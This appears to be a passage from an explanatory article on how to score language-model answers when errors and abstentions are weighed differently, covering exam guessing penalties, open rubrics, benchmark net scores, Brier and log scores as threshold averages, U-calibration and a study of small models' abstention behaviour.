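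In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues survey the research that followed. They distinguish two reasons to reject an input: the model can't reliably tell the possible answers apart, or the input is too unlike its training data. In some of the designs they describe, a separate component checks each prediction and releases or withholds it. In others, rejection is one more output of the same model, as when a language model replies "I don't know". The single-model design lets developers optimise answering and declining together, but it is harder to build.

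### Penalties in exams

Multiple-choice exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, though for a different purpose. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the usual formula. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question,

score = R − W/(k − 1).

A student who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions can expect 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. With k options, each wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) points. Substituting this penalty for L in L/(1 + L) gives a threshold of 1/k, which is the success rate of a blind guess (0.25 with four options).

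Students should hardly ever abstain at so low a threshold. Frary gives the example of a student who doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. The student can expect to get 5 right and 10 wrong by guessing among the remaining options, for a gain of 1⅔ points. For years the instructions on such exams told students not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this advice were likely to outscore equally able students who followed it. Most instructions now encourage students to guess if they can eliminate an option. Frary concludes that examiners should always tell students which strategy will get them the best score.

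Some specialists in testing would drop the penalty for wrong answers. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) shows that, under these formulas, answering never lowers a person's expected score. It recommends counting only right answers, which is less sensitive to differences in motivation and to people's limited ability to judge their own uncertainty. The result about guessing depends on the formulas' low threshold. At t = 0.75, a student choosing between two equally likely options would lose one point on average by guessing.

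The point about motivation and judgement applies at any threshold, since a timid student can score lower than a bolder one who knows no more. That is a defect in an exam meant to measure knowledge. But a language model's readiness to guess affects everyone who relies on its answers, so there is more reason to include it in a model's score than in a student's. Kalai and colleagues compare a good model to a good student, who has the knowledge and knows when guessing is appropriate.

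The exam formula can't supply a penalty for free-text questions, because they have no fixed number of options. A question about a birthday comes closest, with 365 possible dates, but the formula would set the penalty at 1/364 of a point, which would deter almost no guessing. Other questions, such as what "PGGB" stands for, have no list of options. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots that question and got three different wrong answers. For such questions, the evaluator has to choose a threshold by deciding how bad an error is compared with an abstention.

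### Telling the model how it will be scored

The harm an error does depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up acronym, and that overstating the limit on a sign is worse than a small mistake while helping a student study. A model that sees only a question has to guess how heavily the evaluator will penalize errors. Past evaluations usually applied penalties at the scoring stage, where the model could not see them.

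Their remedy is the open rubric, a question that includes the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For a penalty of 1, the evaluator adds a sentence saying that right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. For accuracy grading, the evaluator instead adds an instruction to make a best guess. The same model can then guess freely in one test and be careful in another, as students do. If the penalty is hidden, the result depends partly on whether the model's usual readiness to guess happens to suit that penalty.

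Kalai and colleagues would rather add open rubrics to existing benchmarks than build new benchmarks for hallucinations, or confident falsehoods. They argue that a good result on a specialist test matters little if the model then ranks lower on every well-known leaderboard. In SWE-bench, one of their examples, a model attempts 2,294 software problems, and a faulty program receives the same accuracy score as an admission of uncertainty.

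### The SimpleQA experiment

To test the effect on developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues compared how a simple method for reducing hallucinations performs under different scores. The model answers a question twice, independently, and checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first one; otherwise, it abstains. In February 2026 they applied this consistency check to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They used a closed rubric, which gives no information about scoring, and open rubrics at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

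In this table, the first number in each cell is the model's mean score without the check, and the second is its score with it:

| Model | Closed rubric, penalty 0 | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
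| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy would reject it. But it also cut GPT-5's error rate, which is the first column minus the second, from 44% to 14%. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gave up 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones.

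With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence.

The second column complicates the argument for telling models the penalty. The check raises every score there too, although the models were not told about the penalty, so deducting points for errors was enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also improved scores without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

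Abstaining is pointless at penalty 0, so under the open rubric the researchers prompted the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of running the check. The gains of one or two points there come from having a second attempt, so they aren't evidence that abstaining can improve accuracy, though they do suggest that a developer could adopt a method that adapts to the rubric without losing accuracy. The method takes three calls to the model instead of one, and the researchers did not adjust for the extra calls.

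The earlier comparison between GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, and o4-mini, which rarely did, comes from the same study. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, their closed-rubric results would give GPT-5-mini −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. Both would score lower than a model that always abstained.

GPT-5-mini also led on accuracy when the models were told never to abstain, which is an open rubric with a penalty of 0. Under that instruction, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. Only around 9% of the extra answers were correct, which suggests that its earlier abstentions were mostly sensible. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose even more, from 37% to 46%. Accuracy under a closed rubric had therefore understated how much both models knew.

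### Benchmarks that deduct points for errors

Some published evaluations already use a threshold score, usually with a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" that Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer −1, so the threshold is 0.5. Kalai and colleagues don't think 0.5 is right for every use, but consider it arguably better than the threshold of 0 that accuracy implies.

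The best-known benchmark of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and scores models on an index from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, and it is not penalized for refusing to answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models tested at the launch in November 2025 scored above zero, and the highest score was 13.

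The company released a revised version in October 2026. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The order changes because Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but also got many more wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, meaning that of its replies that weren't right, 11% were wrong answers and the rest were refusals or partial answers. With a net score of 54, that implies it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

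A higher penalty would widen the gap. If the evaluator applied a penalty of 3 to the same replies, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero. At a penalty of 9, the scores would be about 18 and −130. But Fable 5.1 might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated a higher penalty, so these figures don't predict how the models would compare under an open rubric.

With a penalty of 1, a model can still rank first while making many errors. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 set a record on the original version of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to leading accuracy rather than few hallucinations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a score of 40 and a mid-range hallucination rate of 55%. These figures imply that about a fifth of all its replies were wrong. Its score isn't comparable with the October figures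 because the revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

A model can reduce its hallucination rate to zero by declining every question, so the rate is a poor substitute for the net score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the November list, at 4%, but was not among the top three by net score.

Artificial Analysis has also done part of what Kalai and colleagues ask for by penalizing errors in a headline ranking. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the company's main index replaced three benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, with AA-Omniscience and others. The company's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, has a weaker penalty. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is, but the score can't go below zero, so submitting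 low-confidence work never scores worse than submitting nothing.

### Users rarely state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic, because people rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers. Someone who asks about the capacity of a lift expects the model to realise that a wrong number could be dangerous. A closed-rubric test with a suitable penalty for each question could measure whether a model recognises this kind of risk, but evaluators would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

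An open rubric avoids that dispute because every model is given the same threshold, even if the evaluator picked it arbitrarily. Testing at several thresholds measures whether a model can adjust how often it abstains when the threshold changes. A model could pass that test and still answer too often or too rarely in ordinary conversation, where it has to choose the threshold itself.

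## What each score assumes about the user's decision

An evaluator who sets a threshold has to guess how bad an error is for the user. The Brier score has no threshold in its formula, but it is closely related to an average of threshold scores over every threshold from 0 to 1. An evaluator who uses it is therefore guessing that users' thresholds are spread evenly across that range.

### The Brier score as an average

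The derivation is easiest on the scale that gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer. The model always answers with a stated confidence c, and the evaluator again treats any c that isn't above t as an abstention. The answer then gains or loses points at every threshold below c and scores zero at the thresholds above it. Averaging over t with equal weight gives:

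- Right answer: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2
- Wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ t dt = −c²/2

The Brier score is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. Subtracting it from correctness, which is 1 or 0, gives 2c − c² and −c². These are exactly double the two averages, so

average threshold score = ½ × (correctness − Brier score).

The five-answer example confirms this:

| Question | Stated confidence | Grade | Average threshold score |
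| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.49875 |
| 2 | 0.80 | right | 0.48000 |
| 3 | 0.60 | wrong | −0.18000 |
| 4 | 0.30 | wrong | −0.04500 |
| 5 | 0.10 | wrong | −0.00500 |
| Total | | | 0.74875 |

The model got two answers right and had a total Brier score of 0.5025, and (2 − 0.5025) / 2 is also 0.74875. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses double this average as a training reward.

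The formula also explains why the wrong birthday stated with 0.3% confidence had almost no Brier penalty. Only users with a threshold below 0.3% would act on that date, and very few users have one that low if thresholds are spread evenly. Critics of the Brier score worry about users who see the date and believe it, but the average doesn't include those users.

### Other weights

An evaluator can give some thresholds more weight than others. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) is 4 at t = 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 and 0.9, and about 101 at 0.01 and 0.99. Starting the average at a small cut-off ε instead of at zero, an answer with c above ε scores:

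- Right answer: ∫ 1/t dt from ε to c = ln c − ln ε
- Wrong answer: −∫ 1/(1 − t) dt from ε to c = ln(1 − c) − ln(1 − ε)

The terms containing c are the log score with its sign reversed. The cut-off is needed because −ln ε, the bonus for a right answer, grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The bonus is 4.6 points at ε = 0.01 and 6.9 at ε = 0.001. It doesn't depend on c, so it doesn't change which confidence is best to state, but it affects how much a right answer is worth compared with an accurate confidence.

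Counting losses instead of points makes the cut-off unnecessary. Compare the user with someone who knows which answers are right. At threshold t, the user loses 1 − t by rejecting a right answer and t by accepting a wrong one. With a weight w(t), the total losses are:

- Right answer: ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt from c to 1
- Wrong answer: ∫ t w(t) dt from 0 to c

The constant weight w(t) = 2 gives the Brier score, and w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for right-or-wrong outcomes comes from some choice of w. If w is positive everywhere, the rule is strictly proper. A threshold score puts all the weight on one value of t, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

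Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) were the first to describe proper scoring rules with integrals of this kind, according to Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, recognised that the integral runs over two-way decisions with different losses from error. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended the result from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities such as wind speed.

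In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein (2017) interprets the weight a scoring rule gives a threshold as the probability that someone will face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes. He calls the Brier score the most "egalitarian" rule because it weights all thresholds equally. The log score suits people whose important decisions have thresholds near 0 or 1, but only roughly, because its weight keeps rising as the threshold approaches zero. A homeowner deciding on fire insurance cares whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but hardly cares whether it is one in a million or one in ten million.

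The choice of weights can matter a lot in practice. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. The rank correlation between their Brier and log scores was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One forecaster came third on the Brier score but last on the log score, after several confident misses. Ten people is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the usual rules don't always give similar rankings.

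Merkle and Steyvers used a family of rules that weight each threshold t by t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. As both grow in a fixed ratio, the weight concentrates around α/(α + β), and the rule becomes more like a threshold score. With α = 30 and β = 90, nearly all the weight lies near 0.25. Someone who always states 0.85 then gets almost the same score as someone who always states 0.50, although the rule is still strictly proper. An evaluator can therefore choose a rule between the Brier score and a single threshold, depending on how precisely they know the users' threshold.

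### Where models A and B change places

Models A and B from the Brier score example are both right 80% of the time. Model A, which always states 0.95, has a better Brier score than model B, which always states 0.60 (0.1825 against 0.200). On the scale with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, the result per question depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
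| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

The models tie when the threshold is below 0.6, because the evaluator accepts every answer from both, and when it is 0.95 or higher, because the evaluator accepts none. In between, it accepts all of model A's answers and none of model B's. Accepting answers that are right 80% of the time raises the score only if the threshold is below 0.8. Model A's overconfidence therefore does no harm at a threshold of 0.7, nor does model B's underconfidence at 0.9.

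The Brier score adds these results up. When a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t, the difference in A's favor is 0.8 − t at every threshold between 0.6 and 0.95, so A leads below 0.8 and trails above it. The lead adds 0.02 to the average and the deficit subtracts 0.01125. The net lead of 0.00875 is half the difference between the two Brier scores, as the formula requires.

The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 1. Under this weighting, A gains 0.092 over B at thresholds below 0.8 and loses 0.140 at thresholds above it, so B scores better overall by 0.048. A developer whose users all have a threshold of 0.9 should prefer B regardless of which model has the better average.

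### Averaging depends on the scale

At a single threshold, all three scales for the threshold score give models the same ranking. That is no longer true once an evaluator averages over several thresholds. Here are the averages for models A and B at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.9:

| Scale | Model A: t = 0.65, t = 0.9 | Average | Model B: t = 0.65, t = 0.9 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for errors | 0.43, −1.00 | −0.29 | 0, 0 | 0 |
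| Credit for abstaining | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65, 0.90 | 0.775 |
| Divided between the two | 0.15, −0.10 | 0.025 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Model B wins on the first scale, and model A wins on the other two by the same margin of 0.025.

The disagreement arises because the first scale is the divided scale multiplied by 1/(1 − t), so high thresholds count for more. Averaging the first scale over all thresholds from 0 to 1 produces a different scoring rule:

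- Right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 1 dt = c
- Wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c)

Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-Log Hybrid because it behaves like half the Brier-based reward near zero and like the log score near 1. Model A averages 0.351 under it and model B averages 0.417, so B again ranks higher. The rule is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size.

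Choosing a scale therefore means making an assumption about how much users gain from right answers and lose from wrong ones. On the first scale, every user gains the same amount from a right answer, and more cautious users lose more from a wrong one. On the divided scale, the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one add up to 1, so more cautious users gain less from right answers. If a nurse and a student benefit equally from a correct drug dose but the nurse has far more to lose from a wrong one, the first scale describes them better, and the Brier score gives the nurse too little weight.

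Flores and colleagues find the same problem in net benefit, a medical measure with the same penalty for errors, and say it is poorly suited to averaging across thresholds. Moon reports results on two scales wherever the choice of scale affects how they are interpreted. Reporting each threshold separately is safer still. An evaluator who wants a single number should choose the weights explicitly instead of letting the scale determine them.

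### Which users fit which score

A threshold score is the better choice for a product with one kind of user and a known harm from errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) illustrates this with surgery for a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread is far worse than operating unnecessarily, so a surgeon might operate whenever the risk of spread is at least 5%. One test detects 95% of the cases of spread but correctly clears only 50% of the patients without spread, while another detects 50% and clears 95%.

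At the 5% threshold, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 per patient and the specific test 0.098. Even operating on everyone, at 0.158, is better than using the specific test. Yet the specific test has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, because most patients are healthy and the Brier score gives no special weight to the surgeon's 5% threshold. Assel and colleagues conclude that the Brier score does not measure clinical value. Their example shows that the Brier score can rank the wrong test first when the threshold is known, but the example doesn't help an evaluator who has to choose before knowing the threshold.

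A public benchmark is usually in that position, because its readers include students, programmers and hospitals, and most of them will never tell the evaluator how much an error would harm them. Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier or log score when thresholds vary and each decision is independent of the others. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score.

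The Brier score makes the strong assumption that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of its weight falls on thresholds below 0.5, where users would act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right. That is reasonable for someone collecting leads to follow up, but probably not for most people asking factual questions. Not knowing users' thresholds is a reason to avoid relying on a single one, but it doesn't show that they are evenly spread.

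All of these averages depend on users acting on the stated confidence. Flores and colleagues assume a decision-maker who treats it as a probability and chooses the best cut-off. A user who ignores low-confidence warnings behaves as if the threshold were zero, however harmful errors are. If a wrong answer harms this user nine times as much as a right answer helps, models A and B both score −1.00 per question, because the user accepts every answer from both. Model B's lower confidence doesn't protect this user. Only an abstention would, so the threshold score better suits products whose users read the answer and ignore the confidence.

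The opposite is true for users who have a third option, such as checking the answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and acting on a wrong one costs 3, which gives a threshold of 0.75. Suppose also that the user can check any answer for 0.2. At a probability p of being correct, the options are worth:

- Discarding the answer: 0
- Checking it, then using it only if it is right: p − 0.2
- Accepting it unchecked: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

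Checking is better than discarding when p is above 0.2, and accepting is better than checking when p is above about 0.93, so the user now has two thresholds, neither of which is 0.75. If the model abstains below 0.75, the user never sees an answer with p = 0.7, which would have been worth 0.5 after a check. The user does see an answer with p = 0.8, but without a stated confidence may accept it for an expected value of 0.2 instead of checking it for 0.6.

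This user still fits into the family of averages, because on the divided scale the decision is equivalent to a weight of 1 at the lower threshold and 3 at the upper one. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that, for any set of options, a user who makes the best choice given the stated probability is in effect applying a proper scoring rule.

The family doesn't cover users whose decisions about different answers affect one another. An editor with time to check exactly 50 of 500 answers has no fixed threshold, since whether to check one answer depends on the other 499. The editor cares about how many of the errors are among the 50 least confident answers. Flores and colleagues suggest AUROC when the number of checks isn't known in advance.

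### Thresholding afterwards

An evaluator can also apply the threshold after the test, instead of having the model apply it. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence for every question, and the evaluator then decides which answers count at a given threshold. The derivation of the Brier score already used this method. One set of replies is enough to calculate the threshold score at every t, whereas an open rubric needs a new run for each. Moon notes that coverage can't rise with the threshold when something outside the model applies it, because a higher threshold can only remove answers.

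The results are most useful as a plot of the score against t. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, and medical researchers use a similar plot of net benefit, called a decision curve. Here are some points on the plot, on the divided scale, for models A and B and the perfectly calibrated third model from the same example, called C here. Model C assigns 0.90 to 80 answers and 0.40 to the other 20.

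| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.92 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The curves for A and B cross at 0.8, so the evaluator needs to know something about the users to choose between them. Model C is at least as good as both at every threshold, including those not in the table. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the same curve, so a model that dominates another is at least as good under all of these rules.

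If the curves cross, a rough idea of the users' thresholds may still be enough. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, partly in reply to the surgery example, where a range of 5% to 20% might be appropriate. For the Brier score, this amounts to moving any confidence outside the range to the nearest end before calculating the penalty. With a range of 0.85 to 0.95, model B's confidence becomes 0.85 and its score 0.1625, which is better than A's 0.1825. With a range of 0.6 to 0.8, A's confidence becomes 0.80 and its score 0.16, which is better than B's 0.200. Differences in confidence outside the range no longer affect the score, so the evaluator has to be fairly sure of both ends.

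Applying the threshold afterwards is a good compromise for evaluators who can collect confidences, but it grades the model together with the evaluator's filter. If a product shows users the model's replies without such a filter, a good result doesn't mean the model will abstain when it should. The method also can't detect whether a model would change its answer if it knew the threshold, for instance by giving a decade instead of an exact year.

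### Guarantees for unknown users

A model can have a good average score even though some users would do better to ignore its stated confidences. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to question answering. A model gets half its answers right. It states 100% confidence in half its answers, of which 80% are correct, and 0% in the rest, of which 20% are correct. Its Brier score of 0.20 is better than the 0.25 it would get for stating 50% every time.

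A user with a threshold of 0.1 wants to see nearly every answer. Accepting them all scores 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40 per question on the divided scale. If the user trusts the model and discards the answers marked 0%, a fifth of which are right, the score falls to 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.35. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, some forecasts do no worse than the constant baseline under that rule but leave some other user clearly worse off.

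U-calibration measures the regret of the worst-off user instead of averaging over users. A user's regret is how much better they would have done if the model had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper scoring rule with bounded scores. If this error is small, no user with bounded gains and losses does much worse by trusting the model's confidences than by relying on its overall accuracy.

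Kleinberg and colleagues show that checking only single-threshold rules is enough to find the largest regret across all these rules to within a factor of two. An evaluator can therefore estimate it from the plot of score against threshold. The baseline for models A, B and C is to state 0.80 every time. On the divided scale, A falls furthest below this baseline, by 0.15, at a threshold just under 0.95. B falls furthest below it, by 0.20, at a threshold of 0.6. C never falls below it. B is better than A for cautious users, but B's worst-off user loses more than A's.

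Calibration also protects users whose gains and losses aren't known in advance. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when these lie between −1 and 1, a user's regret is at most four times the calibration error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes a related guarantee, "no surprises", under which users lose as much on average as they expected to. Model A lacks this property. With a penalty of 9 for errors, a user who trusts its stated confidence of 0.95 expects an average of +0.50 per question but gets −1.00.

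The constant baseline makes U-calibration fairly lenient. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who states 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. No user would do better with a constant 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero, yet many users would benefit from correcting those numbers to 0% and 100%. Hu and Wu therefore measure the largest gain that any user with bounded payoffs could get from such a correction, which they call the calibration decision loss. This loss is at most twice the expected calibration error.

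A user's loss from miscalibration can be much smaller than the expected calibration error, because many calibration errors don't change the user's decision. Suppose a forecaster states 40% when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because they make the same choices as they would with the correct probabilities.

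*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out a practical flaw in Hu and Wu's measure. If every stated probability is slightly different, each has only one outcome, so correcting it in hindsight always gives 0% or 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can then appear to have a substantial error, however large the sample. Bairaktari and colleagues solve this by having users round the probabilities before acting, and they give a measure that an evaluator can estimate reliably when users do so. The flaw is probably less serious for language models, which tend to repeat a few confidence values.

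Other researchers have studied how well a forecaster can keep regret low for all users at once when it learns each outcome only after making its forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method whose total regret grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so quadrupling the number of forecasts halves the average regret. For events with K possible outcomes, Luo and Senapati (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, show that the lowest achievable worst-case total regret over T forecasts grows with √(KT). *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) gives a single method whose expected regret is at most 4√(KT) under every bounded proper scoring rule and grows only with the logarithm of T under smooth rules such as the Brier score.

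These guarantees are broad, but a forecaster can meet them using past outcomes alone, without any insight into individual questions. The guarantees don't cover the log score, which has no upper limit, or users who ignore the stated probabilities. For a language model, a low U-calibration error is best treated as a minimum safety check, because it doesn't show that the model's confidences are informative.

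### Sampling error on 500 questions

The two scores also differ in how much they vary by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 500 questions. It states 0.95 confidence in 200 answers, of which 190 are right, and 0.60 confidence in the other 300, of which 180 are right. At t = 0.9, the evaluator accepts only the first group. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the model scores 190 − 90 = 100 points, or 0.20 per question.

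This result depends on just ten errors. If the model had made 13 errors in that group on a similar set of 500 questions, the score would have been 187 − 117 = 70 points, or 0.14 per question. The Brier score would have risen only from 0.163 to 0.168.

The standard error, the typical size of such chance variation, is 0.063 for the threshold score and 0.008 for the Brier score. But the scores have different units, so it is fairer to compare each model's gain over a simple baseline with the error in that gain:

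| Score | Baseline | Gain per question | Standard error of the gain | Error as a share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold score, t = 0.9 | always abstain | 0.200 | 0.063 | 31% |
| Brier score | always state 0.74 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 18% |

For the same relative precision, the threshold score would need about 1,400 questions. Rescaling it wouldn't help, because the gain and the error would change by the same factor. Thresholding afterwards has the same problem at high thresholds, so the plot needs error bands. Ehm and colleagues include 95% bands in theirs, and Moon estimates intervals by resampling the questions 2,000 times.

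However, a score at a single threshold sometimes compares two models more precisely than the Brier score does. On 500 questions, model A's lead over model B on the Brier score is 0.0175, with a standard error of 0.0125, so it could easily be chance. At t = 0.9, model B leads by 1.00 with a standard error of 0.18, which is very unlikely to be chance. The Brier score combines thresholds where A is better with thresholds where B is better, so most of the difference cancels out. An evaluator who knows that users need 90% confidence can distinguish these two models with far fewer questions by testing at that threshold.

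## Whether models can do what each score asks

A threshold score requires a model to compare its probability of being correct with t, and a proper scoring rule requires it to state that probability. The comparisons so far have taken the model's stated confidence, or its decision to abstain, as given. If a model can't do what the score requires, an evaluator may mistake the failure for ignorance of the subject or for recklessness.

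The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Several other studies help explain why.

### Offering an abstention and stating a threshold

Moon's study, the most detailed of these, tested 12 published checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. For each family, the study used the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), the one saved after preference training (training on which of two replies is better) and the final release. The models answered 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works.

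Moon used Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, worded so that an abstention earns t points. At t = 0.75, every checkpoint scored lower than a program that always abstains. On the scale that penalizes errors, where that program scores 0, the checkpoints scored between −1.08 and −0.23 per question.

On 500 of the questions, Moon then added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". At t = 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points when it should have risen. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points.

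| Abstention rate (%) | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3, final | 12 | 80 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3, final | 2 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2, final | 1 | 5 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3, final | 5 | 12 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 94 |
| Average of all 12 | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |

With the line, the model already abstained 93% of the time at t = 0.5, so it had little room to abstain more. But its abstention didn't rise without the line either, where it had plenty of room. Moon also tested four other open models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

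An abstention rate that stays flat as the threshold rises can also be consistent with the rule. If nearly all of a model's answers have less than a 50% chance of being right, it should abstain on nearly all questions at every threshold from 0.5 up. With the line, the final OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. When told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right, so many of the abstentions were sensible.

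Decisions on individual questions are harder to reconcile with the rule. A model that follows it can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed. Without the line, the checkpoints were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final OLMo 3 was on 40%. Moon acknowledges that stating a different threshold might itself change the model's estimate, and that some reversals could be noise.

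The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, the model abstained 24% of the time when the same rule was expressed as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. Asking the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, with no threshold or scores, raised abstention to 55%.

It isn't always clear what counts as an abstention, either. Without the extra line, 12.7% of replies at t = 0.75 declared an abstention in their first sentence, and the grader, a language model, judged another 7.7% to be abstentions from their content. More than a third of the abstentions were therefore undeclared, including nearly all of those from OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. With the extra line, the two ways of counting disagreed on only 0.4% of replies. An evaluator who doesn't require fixed wording may be measuring how the grader reads vague answers as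 much as what the model decides.

### Supplying the probability

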